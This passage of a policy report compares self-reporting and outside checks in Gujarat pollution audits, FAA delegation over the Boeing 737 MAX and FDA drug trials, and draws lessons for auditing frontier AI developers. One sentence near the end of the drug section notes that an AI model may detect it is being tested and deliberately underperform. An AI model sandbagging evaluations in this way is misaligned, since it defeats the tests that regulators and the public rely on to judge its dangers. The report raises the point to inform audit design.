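Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The re-checks found 59 percent of plants over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the study's estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

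| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the re-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore eliminated about four-fifths of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants that couldn't choose them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

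About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. This figure is less solid than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the worst plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Better information might have changed much less under a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

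Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The changes probably also depend on each other. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could bribe an auditor on a fixed salary. If plants did the hiring, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks.

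About 70 percent of plants in Gujarat submitted an audit report under each system, so counting audits would have shown the same amount of outside checking in both groups, even though much of the checking under the old system was fictitious. The regulator took the results seriously, and its revised scheme of 2015 adopted random assignment, predetermined fees and re-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

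### How far this carries over to AI

The Gujarat result is directly relevant to the Illinois audit because a frontier developer there will choose and pay its own auditor. The Act's ban on fees that depend on the findings wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, since an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again the next year. Proposals to pay AI auditors differently are meant to address the same problem, and Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors.

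Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and all of them could take the same standard measurements. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign hacking experts to check a claim about biology. Scholl also objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors develop better tests.

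Re-checks depend on settled methods. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large difference meant that someone had made a mistake. Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt, and an auditor can ask the bank how much cash a company has. Scores for AI models depend more on the tester's choices, such as how to count refusals, so two teams can get different results without either making a mistake.

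The larger difference is that supervisors can check banks' risk estimates against outcomes. Behn and colleagues showed that German banks' estimates were too low by comparing them with how many of thousands of loans defaulted within a year. Nobody can check a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because there is no catastrophe rate to compare it with. Yet the German banks kept understating their risks in every year of the study, even though supervisors could see the defaults.

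*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the checking themselves where the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, verification was expensive and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Frontier AI meets all four conditions, so on this evidence the auditing of company accounts, which private firms mostly do, may be the wrong model for testing the most dangerous capabilities. However, the study didn't measure how well the checking works in each industry.

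## Aircraft makers that certify their own designs

Stein and colleagues found that American public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks on new airliners, collecting the evidence and judging it. But the manufacturers' employees do most of this work on the government's behalf. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to official data quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

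The committee investigated after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that approves aircraft. The report also quotes at length from other inquiries, including those by the Transportation Department's inspector general, accident investigators and an international team of regulators. These inquiries and the report largely agree on the main facts.

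### How the FAA approves a design

Congress first allowed the government to delegate certification work in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. For a long time the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of them employed by manufacturers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005 and fully in place in 2009, it authorises whole companies instead. Boeing appoints and manages about 1,500 of its employees as designees, who can find on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. When they do this work, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing still pays them and employs their supervisors, so their findings don't count as independent verification.

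| Step | Who does it | What happened with the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Plan how to show that the design meets each standard | The company proposes; the FAA decides which plans to keep | The FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016 |
| Test and analyse the design | The company | Boeing did this from 2012 or earlier |
| Find that the evidence meets the standard | The FAA for what it keeps, designees for the rest | Designees got the final say on two key safety analyses |
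| Examine unusual features in an "issue paper" | The FAA | 88 papers, none specifically on the software involved in the crashes |
| Review pilots' manuals and training | The FAA | The FAA let Boeing leave the software out of the manual |
| Issue the type certificate, which approves the design | The FAA | March 2017 |
| Issue an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft | The FAA, or designees if it lets them | The FAA took this back in 2019 |

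The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk matters and keep whatever is new or critical to safety. But it relies mostly on the manufacturer to tell it which features are new or critical.

### How the software became more powerful

Boeing mounted the MAX's large new engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. In some manoeuvres this pushed the nose up, which could lead to a stall, a loss of lift. The controls also didn't feel as smooth near a stall as FAA rules require. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

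The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

At first, MCAS on the MAX could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds in conditions airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly.

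Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation, typically in about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this in successive versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Several designees knew about it, but nobody told the FAA because no rule specifically required them to.

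Designees inside Boeing had the expertise to spot the danger, and they asked some of the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016, a designee asked about the repeated activations after a test pilot had struggled with them. Boeing concluded that the activations didn't really violate any requirement, made minor adjustments and didn't tell the FAA about the concern.

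On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had triggered MCAS on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. Indonesian investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS could mistake it for the speed trim system, an older function that moves the stabiliser more slowly. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times during a six-minute Ethiopian Airlines flight that ended in a crash, killing 157 people.

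### What the FAA knew

Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, and some of its documents called it new. But in 2013 some Boeing employees worried that emphasising that it was new would have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name internally and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A designee approved the plan. Training mattered commercially because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions.

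On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the change, agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing says it told regulators many times about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. But the international team found that Boeing hadn't updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the change. It also found that the information reached separate groups within the FAA in fragments, so none of them could easily see what MCAS as a whole might do.

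The FAA initially kept the authority to approve both of the safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted a version of the first and delegated approval of that analysis to Boeing's designees. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the MAX two months later. Although the FAA had received versions of both analyses, it didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to DOT OIG's summary of its 2021 audit.

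This is probably the clearest example so far of a self-report reducing independent verification. In an earlier review, the inspector general concluded that MCAS got no detailed FAA review because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing system that would activate only under limited conditions. The international team believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, and that work on the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. The team made this judgement with hindsight, knowing what to look for, but nothing comparable exists for frontier AI.

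A compliance audit might well have found nothing wrong. DOT OIG reports that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no violations.

### Whether delegation cost the FAA its expertise

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. There was one engineer for every 62 designees, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the job.

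One explanation is that the FAA was short of staff before it delegated. As aircraft became more complex, the FAA couldn't examine everything, so it used the manufacturers' engineers. The House committee takes this view of the MAX, attributing the extensive delegation to inadequate FAA staffing. If so, delegation didn't displace much checking, because the FAA lacked the people to do it.

But delegation also seems to have made the FAA's remaining staff less effective. The international team suspected that some FAA engineers lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they hadn't been involved enough. Under the newer system, Boeing's managers stood between designees and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this, partly so that its specialists would have fewer questions to answer, but the specialists also learned about problems from those questions.

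Both explanations can be true. Suppose an agency has 20 engineers who can each examine three certification plans a year, and manufacturers submit 90 plans. The agency examines 60 and delegates 30. Five engineers then retire, and the legislature doesn't replace them because delegation has worked well. The agency now examines 45 plans and delegates 45. With less practice, each engineer can soon manage only two plans a year, so the agency examines 30 and delegates 60. At every stage its managers can truthfully say they delegate because they are short of staff, although delegation is also the reason nobody fixed the shortage.

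In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and rely more on audits after the fact. The unions had jobs to protect, and the reorganisation took effect only after the FAA had certified the MAX, so it doesn't explain that failure. It does suggest that the agency planned to do less checking because designees would do more. It is harder to say whether delegation had already reduced the number of engineers. The staffing figures describe the office around the time of the crashes, and a proper test would need yearly figures for engineers, budgets and workload from before 2005. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee delegation, so even the agency may not have known how short of staff it was. The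 same audit found that the FAA's oversight often picked up minor matters such as paperwork errors.

The MAX figures suggest that staffing wasn't the whole explanation. The FAA kept 59 plans in 2013 and only 12 in November 2016, and its capacity is unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in three years. Some of the handover may be normal, since an agency can reasonably delegate more once it understands a project. But the FAA handed over the MCAS approvals after the software had become much more powerful, and without understanding the change.

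Hiring more engineers wouldn't have helped where FAA managers overruled the ones they had. The committee found that senior managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a later staff survey, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the FAA's wider safety organisation responded, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

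### The 2020 reform and Boeing's certificates

Designees were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 allowed larger fines for manufacturers that put undue pressure on designees. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged that Boeing had done so. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose the workings and possible failures of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, which would cover MCAS.

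The Act also set up the expert panel, which finished its review in 2024 after more than 250 interviews. By then, Boeing had separated the management of designees from its design engineers. The panel found that this reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still punish designees through their pay or furlough ranking. The panel had to work under a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Outside assessors at AI companies work under similar restrictions.

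Keeping a test inside the agency doesn't guarantee that it is independent. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, it used a simulator to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original certification had relied on a wrong assumption about those reaction times. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the tests. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, two of the 14 recommendations it made in 2021 remain open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models, such as the MAX, which was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

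The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. When the MAX returned to service, the FAA (2020) committed to reviewing every newly built one in person. After a door-sized panel blew out of a MAX in flight in 2024, the FAA capped production (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks and issued them itself in the others. After eight months in which Boeing's findings and its own were comparable, the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026.

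Few regulators get such a direct comparison between a company's checks and their own. The comparison has limits, because Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and had a strong reason to do well while the FAA was comparing results. The FAA also intends to move its inspectors to earlier stages of production rather than withdraw them, so the total amount of checking need not fall.

But this comparison can't show whether Boeing should approve its own designs. These certificates come at the end of production, and inspectors checking the quality of each aircraft wouldn't catch a flaw in the approved design, such as the one in MCAS. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

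### The safety record

The best argument for delegation is that flying became much safer while the FAA was using it, so delegation evidently doesn't make flying dangerous by itself. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the agency reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than 10 million US commercial flights a year. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know an aircraft better than any visiting inspector could.

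The record is weaker evidence for the system the FAA introduced in 2005. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so none of the 346 deaths appear in the American figures. Airliners also stay in service for decades, so many of those flying between 2010 and 2018 had designs that the FAA approved under the older system. The House committee discusses two new Boeing models from the later period. Regulators have grounded both, the 787 over battery fires and the MAX over the crashes, though the committee doesn't blame delegation for everything that went wrong. It also argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

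### What aviation has that AI lacks

Boeing added MCAS partly because the MAX wouldn't otherwise have met a rule on how an aircraft must handle near a stall. MCAS was badly flawed, but the government set the rule and Boeing couldn't change it. A frontier AI developer in California sets its own thresholds and can revise them. No one has to find that the developer meets them before it releases a model, so California's system involves less checking than the FAA's delegation does. Boeing's designees have a legal duty to act for the FAA, but no one at OpenAI has a legal duty to act for the state when judging whether Astra is safe.

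An airliner also can't enter service without a type certificate, and the FAA can ground it afterwards. The agency was slow to use this power. It let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, and it was the last aviation authority to ground the aircraft after the second. An advantage of having several authorities that make their own decisions is that the others didn't have to wait for the FAA. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires approval before release.

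Government investigators try to establish the cause of an air crash whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators traced the MAX crashes to faulty sensor readings that triggered MCAS, and American investigators identified which safety reviews the FAA had delegated. The closest equivalent in AI is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which depended on an invitation from OpenAI.

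To apply these arrangements to AI, a government would need staff who could do the work themselves. Stein and colleagues suggest, in what they call a rough first estimate, that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union could take hundreds of public employees.

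## Drug trials run by the companies that sell the drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on evidence from the seller, but unlike the aviation regulator it keeps the final checks for its own staff. A company that wants to sell a new drug designs the trials, pays for them and analyses the results. The FDA's doctors and statisticians then go through the data again, and the company can't sell the drug until they approve it. Of 302 applications that companies submitted for new kinds of drug between 2000 and 2012, the FDA approved half at the first attempt and almost three-quarters in the end.

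### From the trial plan to the decision

| Step | What the company does | What limits its freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | Chooses the patients, the dose, the comparison (often a placebo) and the main outcome | The FDA receives the plan before the trial starts |
| Registration | Enters the trial in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov | Leading medical journals have required this since 2005, and a 2007 law requires it for many trials |
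| Trial | Pays doctors and hospitals to treat the patients | In most large trials, chance decides who gets the drug, and neither patients nor doctors know who did |
| Submission | Sends the FDA its mid- and late-stage trials, with data on individual patients | Leaving something out can delay or sink the application |
| Reanalysis | Answers the FDA's questions | Reviewers redo the company's analyses and add their own |
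| Site inspection | Has its trial sites open their records | Inspectors compare the submitted data with patients' records |
| Decision | Sells the drug for the approved use, or tries again | The FDA can refuse, and can withdraw an approval later |

An old FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, explains that a reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients to count and reanalyze the drug's effectiveness using a different set. The choice of patients can change the result. Suppose 40 of 100 patients recover on a drug and 30 of 100 recover on a placebo. Twenty of the patients on the drug quit early because of side effects, and none of them recovered. If the company leaves those 20 out, it can report a recovery rate of 50 percent (40 of 80). A reviewer with the individual records can put them back and get 40 percent, which a reader can't do from the company's percentage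 alone.

The FDA also wants to know how the data changed. AstraZeneca submitted a corrected dataset late in the agency's review of a version of its lupus drug Saphnelo that is injected under the skin. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s CRLs reveal critical errors in AstraZeneca’s Saphnelo data*, the FDA's refusal letter asked for corrected raw data, an explanation of how the errors were found, and a patient-by-patient list of every change. Zhu wants AI developers to provide a similar list when they revise their safety frameworks.

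### What the FDA saw and doctors didn't

Companies have to send the FDA their failed trials as well as their successful ones, so researchers can use its files to find out what is missing from medical journals. Turner and colleagues (2008) did this for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did it again, under the same title, for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

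| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| – not published | 1 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| – published as such | 3 | 7 |
| – published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Share of all trials that were positive | 51% | 50% |
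| Share of published trials that looked positive | 94% | 71% |
| Drug's average advantage over placebo, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Drug's average advantage over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations, and they show that the journals exaggerated the older drugs' benefit by about a third. The 2022 paper classifies one of the older trials differently, so it counts 4 of 37 negative trials as openly published instead of 3 of 36, but this makes little difference.

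The FDA approved vilazodone, one of the newer antidepressants, in 2011 based on two positive trials. The FDA also had the results of five trials in which the drug had failed, none of which the company published. Some of those five tested doses that the FDA didn't approve, so the full record isn't quite as bad as two successes in seven trials. But a doctor who searched the journals would have found only the two positive trials.

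Two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint paper that departed from the original plan in how it handled patients who had dropped out. The combined result was positive with this method but not with the planned one. The FDA had the plan from the start, so it could tell that the analysis had changed.

The companies weren't necessarily to blame for every missing paper. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell in 2008 how often companies and researchers had failed to submit a paper and how often journals had rejected one. The FDA was much better informed than the doctors who prescribed the drugs, but a regulator's private access to the evidence doesn't protect people who have to rely on the published version. California is closer to the doctors' position, because most of what it gets from AI developers is what they publish.

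Journals became more reliable for the newer drugs. Turner and colleagues think compulsory registration played a major part, though they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The sample is also very small, at four drugs. All the hidden failures came from two of them, and the two that the FDA approved in 2013 had none. If only the doses that the FDA clearly approved are counted, the newer drugs' benefit is the same in both sets of data.

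### Results that favour the sponsor

Reanalysis can't do much about a trial designed around a question that suits the company. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

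The usual signs of a badly run trial don't explain the difference. Company trials did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers conclude that there is an industry bias that standard checklists don't detect. Trial design is a likely source. A company can make its drug look better by comparing it with a placebo or a weak dose of a rival, even if it then runs the trial impeccably. A more innocent explanation is that companies mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising, and both probably contribute.

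AI developers have the same freedom when they choose which tests stand in for a danger, as OpenAI did for Astra.

### Where the checks are thin

The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1 percent of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. Inspectors favour sites with many patients or odd results, so they cover more of the evidence than that figure suggests, but they will probably never visit most sites.

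Public reporting has been weaker still. The 2007 law gives companies, universities and other sponsors a year after the last measurement of a trial's main outcome to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov. A rule clarifying which trials this covered took effect only in 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 percent of them, and had done so on time for 1,722, or 40.9 percent.

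Companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of sponsors outside industry and the federal government. The government did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of its own trials on time. Commercial secrecy therefore can't be the main reason for missing results. Large sponsors with many trials were far more likely to comply than small ones, which suggests that having staff to do the paperwork matters a lot. But companies that missed the deadline were more likely than other late sponsors to leave their results unreported, so some of them may have had something to hide.

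The FDA could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimate that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no sign that it had fined anyone. These fines are far larger than those in state laws on frontier AI, but they evidently had little effect while nobody collected them.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It said that 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) cites an independent tracker that puts the figure at 21.5 percent. If the tracker counts trials roughly as DeVito and colleagues did, the share with missing results has fallen from 36 percent since 2019. TranspariMED, which campaigns for open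 trial data, counts eight FDA warning letters so far and no fines. It partly blames the law's drafting, because FDA staff must search each trial's files to learn whether the law applies. Legislators writing rules for AI tests could avoid this problem by defining coverage in terms that anyone can look up.

Even so, the registry lets outsiders count the trials whose results never appeared, because sponsors register a trial before they know how it will turn out. Outsiders can't do this for AI because they don't know how many tests a frontier developer ran.

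Companies also pay for much of the FDA's checking. Under a 1992 law, they pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for most new drugs, and such fees cover about two-thirds of what the agency spends on regulating medicines. Congress renews the law every five years after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, which gives companies some influence over how fast the agency works. But a company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator instead, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. These fees are therefore much less worrying than those Gujarat's factories paid to auditors they had chosen themselves.

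The FDA's own flexibility may be a bigger weakness, because a trial plan constrains a company only if the agency enforces it. About a tenth of the drugs it approved from 2018 on had failed on a main outcome in at least one pivotal trial, meaning a trial meant to prove that the drug works. According to RAPS (2023), a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA pointed to success in another pivotal trial in 13 of these 21 cases, which is reasonable, but in 7 it pointed to a favourable analysis that someone had devised afterwards. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had concerns about 3 of 24 drugs that the FDA had approved by a faster route. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns among its own reviewers or advisers, and for two of them it had considered analyses outside the company's original plan.

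Some trial results that supported a drug's approval change when they are reassessed. Amgen asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge again, without knowing who had taken its drug Tavneos, whether patients in the drug's main trial had gone into remission. According to Zamann Pharma's *FDA Weighs Tavneos Withdrawal; Amgen’s Reanalysis Fails to Confirm Week-52 Superiority* (2026), Tavneos still did no worse than the steroid it was compared with, but the reanalysis did not confirm that it did better after a year. In July, the FDA was considering whether to withdraw the drug. Duke could reassess the results only because the trial had kept records on each patient, which is a good argument for making AI developers keep their test transcripts.

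### Whether company trials displaced public ones

A government that can rely on companies to test drugs has less reason to pay for trials itself. Ehrhardt, Appel and Meinert (2015) counted the trials that sponsors newly registered on ClinicalTrials.gov each year, and Doyle, in *NIH-Funded Trials Dip, Industry Trials on the Rise*, gives their figures. Trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, fell by 24 percent between 2006 and 2014, while industry-funded trials rose by 43 percent. Two later studies bring the picture closer to the present:

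| Count | Years | Industry | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrhardt, Appel and Meinert: newly registered trials, by funder | 2006, 2014 | 4,585, then 6,550 | 1,376, then 1,048 (NIH) |
| Gresham and colleagues: trials by year of start and lead sponsor | 2006, 2014, 2020 | 3,558, then 4,581, then 4,918 | 523, then 350, then 270 |
| Sullenger and colleagues: trials with an American site, by funder | 2018, 2023 | 39.5%, then 35.8% | 14.9%, then 16.9% (NIH) |

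The three rows don't form one series because the sources classified trials differently. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022) classified trials only by lead sponsor, so its government figures leave out trials that a university led with NIH money. *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023* (Sullenger, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classified trials by funding but excluded those that took place entirely abroad.

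Other explanations fit the first two rows at least as well as displacement does. The NIH's budget fell by 14 percent after inflation between 2006 and 2014, which would probably have reduced its trials regardless of what companies did. Shares can also mislead, because the total number of newly registered trials almost doubled, from 9,321 to 18,400, mostly because of other sponsors, many of them researchers outside the United States. Industry's share therefore fell too, from 49 to 36 percent, even though its number of trials rose.

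The timing is a more serious problem for the displacement explanation. Since 1962, Congress has required proof from well-controlled trials that drugs work, so the FDA was relying on company trials long before 2006. The policy stayed much the same, so it doesn't easily explain the later fall.

That reliance may have grown more recently. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that industry sponsored 44.6 percent of all registered studies of drugs approved in 2016 and 80.4 percent of those for drugs approved in 2024, though the share fluctuated in between. But the NIH's share of American trials rose slightly between 2018 and 2023, when it should have fallen if industry sponsorship had pushed out public money.

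Narayan and colleagues also found that the FDA was approving drugs on fewer trials. The average fell from 3.41 per drug in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4 percent of new drugs had only one. Checking is weaker as a result, because a second trial can show that the first was a fluke, even if the same company runs both. Congress had encouraged more flexibility in a 2016 law, but the researchers say their study can't establish what caused the change. Pressure to get drugs to patients sooner seems at least as likely a cause as growing trust in companies.

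Some evidence suggests that industry and the government fund different kinds of trials. Industry funded 86 percent of the large late-stage drug trials that began in 2018 with an American site, according to Sullenger and colleagues. Among trials that began in 2023, nearly half of NIH trials tested behavioural treatments, compared with 2 percent of industry trials. The government may have left drugs to the companies and spent its money on questions that no company would pay to answer. That would be a form of displacement, but patients could well be better off. Testing this explanation would require knowing which drug trials the NIH would have funded if companies hadn't, and registries don't record trials that never took place.

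In 2025 the government terminated grants supporting 383 of the 11,008 NIH-funded trials then under way, according to CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. These latest cuts had nothing to do with company trials.

### What AI testing could copy

Drug companies hand over so much information mainly because they can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The American states with frontier AI laws don't have that leverage over developers.

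A legislature could copy some of the other features of drug regulation without creating an approval system. It could require developers to file their test plans beforehand and to submit every test of a dangerous capability, including the ones that went badly, with the transcripts. It could also require blinding, so that the people who grade a model's answers don't know which model wrote them. An AI regulator would have one advantage over the FDA, because it could repeat many tests within days, while a large drug trial takes hundreds of patients and many months.

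Other features of drug regulation apply less well to AI. The tablet in a pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial, and the FDA approves it for a particular illness at a particular dose. People use a frontier model for thousands of purposes, and its developer can change its instructions, tools and safeguards after release. A good test result therefore covers a much smaller part of what the model will do. A regulator could approve models only for listed uses, but this would exclude the unlisted uses that provide much of their value.

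Unlike a drug, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Placebos and blinding wouldn't help with this, because they deal with the expectations of patients and doctors.

Even good trials are poor at finding rare harms. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients. If all 440 took the drug, a trial would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug, and doctors and patients can send them in without going through the company. Incident reports could also help reveal rare harms from AI, but when a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, there may be no outsider to report it.

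## Ways to tie developers' reports to outside checks

American states could make AI developers' reports more useful even without the FDA's power to refuse approval. Some proposals would make the reports easier to test, while others would change who does the testing, who pays for it or how much the testers can see. A good design ensures that a more specific report makes each outside check more informative, and keeps the check from becoming just another document for the developer to file.

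### Reports that outsiders can check

The easiest change to make is Zhu's proposal that developers list every edit to their safety frameworks, since software can produce such a list in seconds. Developers could then no longer weaken a promise without disclosing it, although readers could easily miss the one important edit in a list of 80. Each entry should therefore state whether the edit made the promise stronger or weaker.

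Registering tests in advance would make selective reporting harder. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do this, fixing their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. If developers did the same, readers could count the registered tests whose results were never published, as they can with drug trials. For GPT-6 Astra, a dated registry entry would show whether OpenAI chose its new biology tests and thresholds before it saw the model's scores. A regulator could keep sensitive details confidential.

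The main weakness of registration is that AI tests are quick to run. A developer can run a test in an afternoon and register it only if the score looks good, whereas a drug company can't secretly treat hundreds of patients before it registers a trial. Registration therefore needs a trustworthy log of which tests the developer ran and when. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen.

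If developers kept their raw results, an inspector could check their grading with little work. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test transcripts and has graded 5 percent of them too leniently. An inspector who rereads 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But if the important evidence is a single transcript in which the model completes a dangerous task, the same sample has only a 0.6 percent chance of including it. The inspector would have to search all 10,000, probably with AI help, and would still need some assurance that nobody had deleted the transcript.

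*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that better documentation can make frontier AI development both safer and cheaper. Storage is cheap, but keeping transcripts about biological weapons secure is not. The larger problem is that these changes make outside checks more productive without giving anyone the right to carry them out. California's emergency office has no duty to examine even the current frameworks, so more detailed ones could go unread.

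### A clean audit of the wrong dangers

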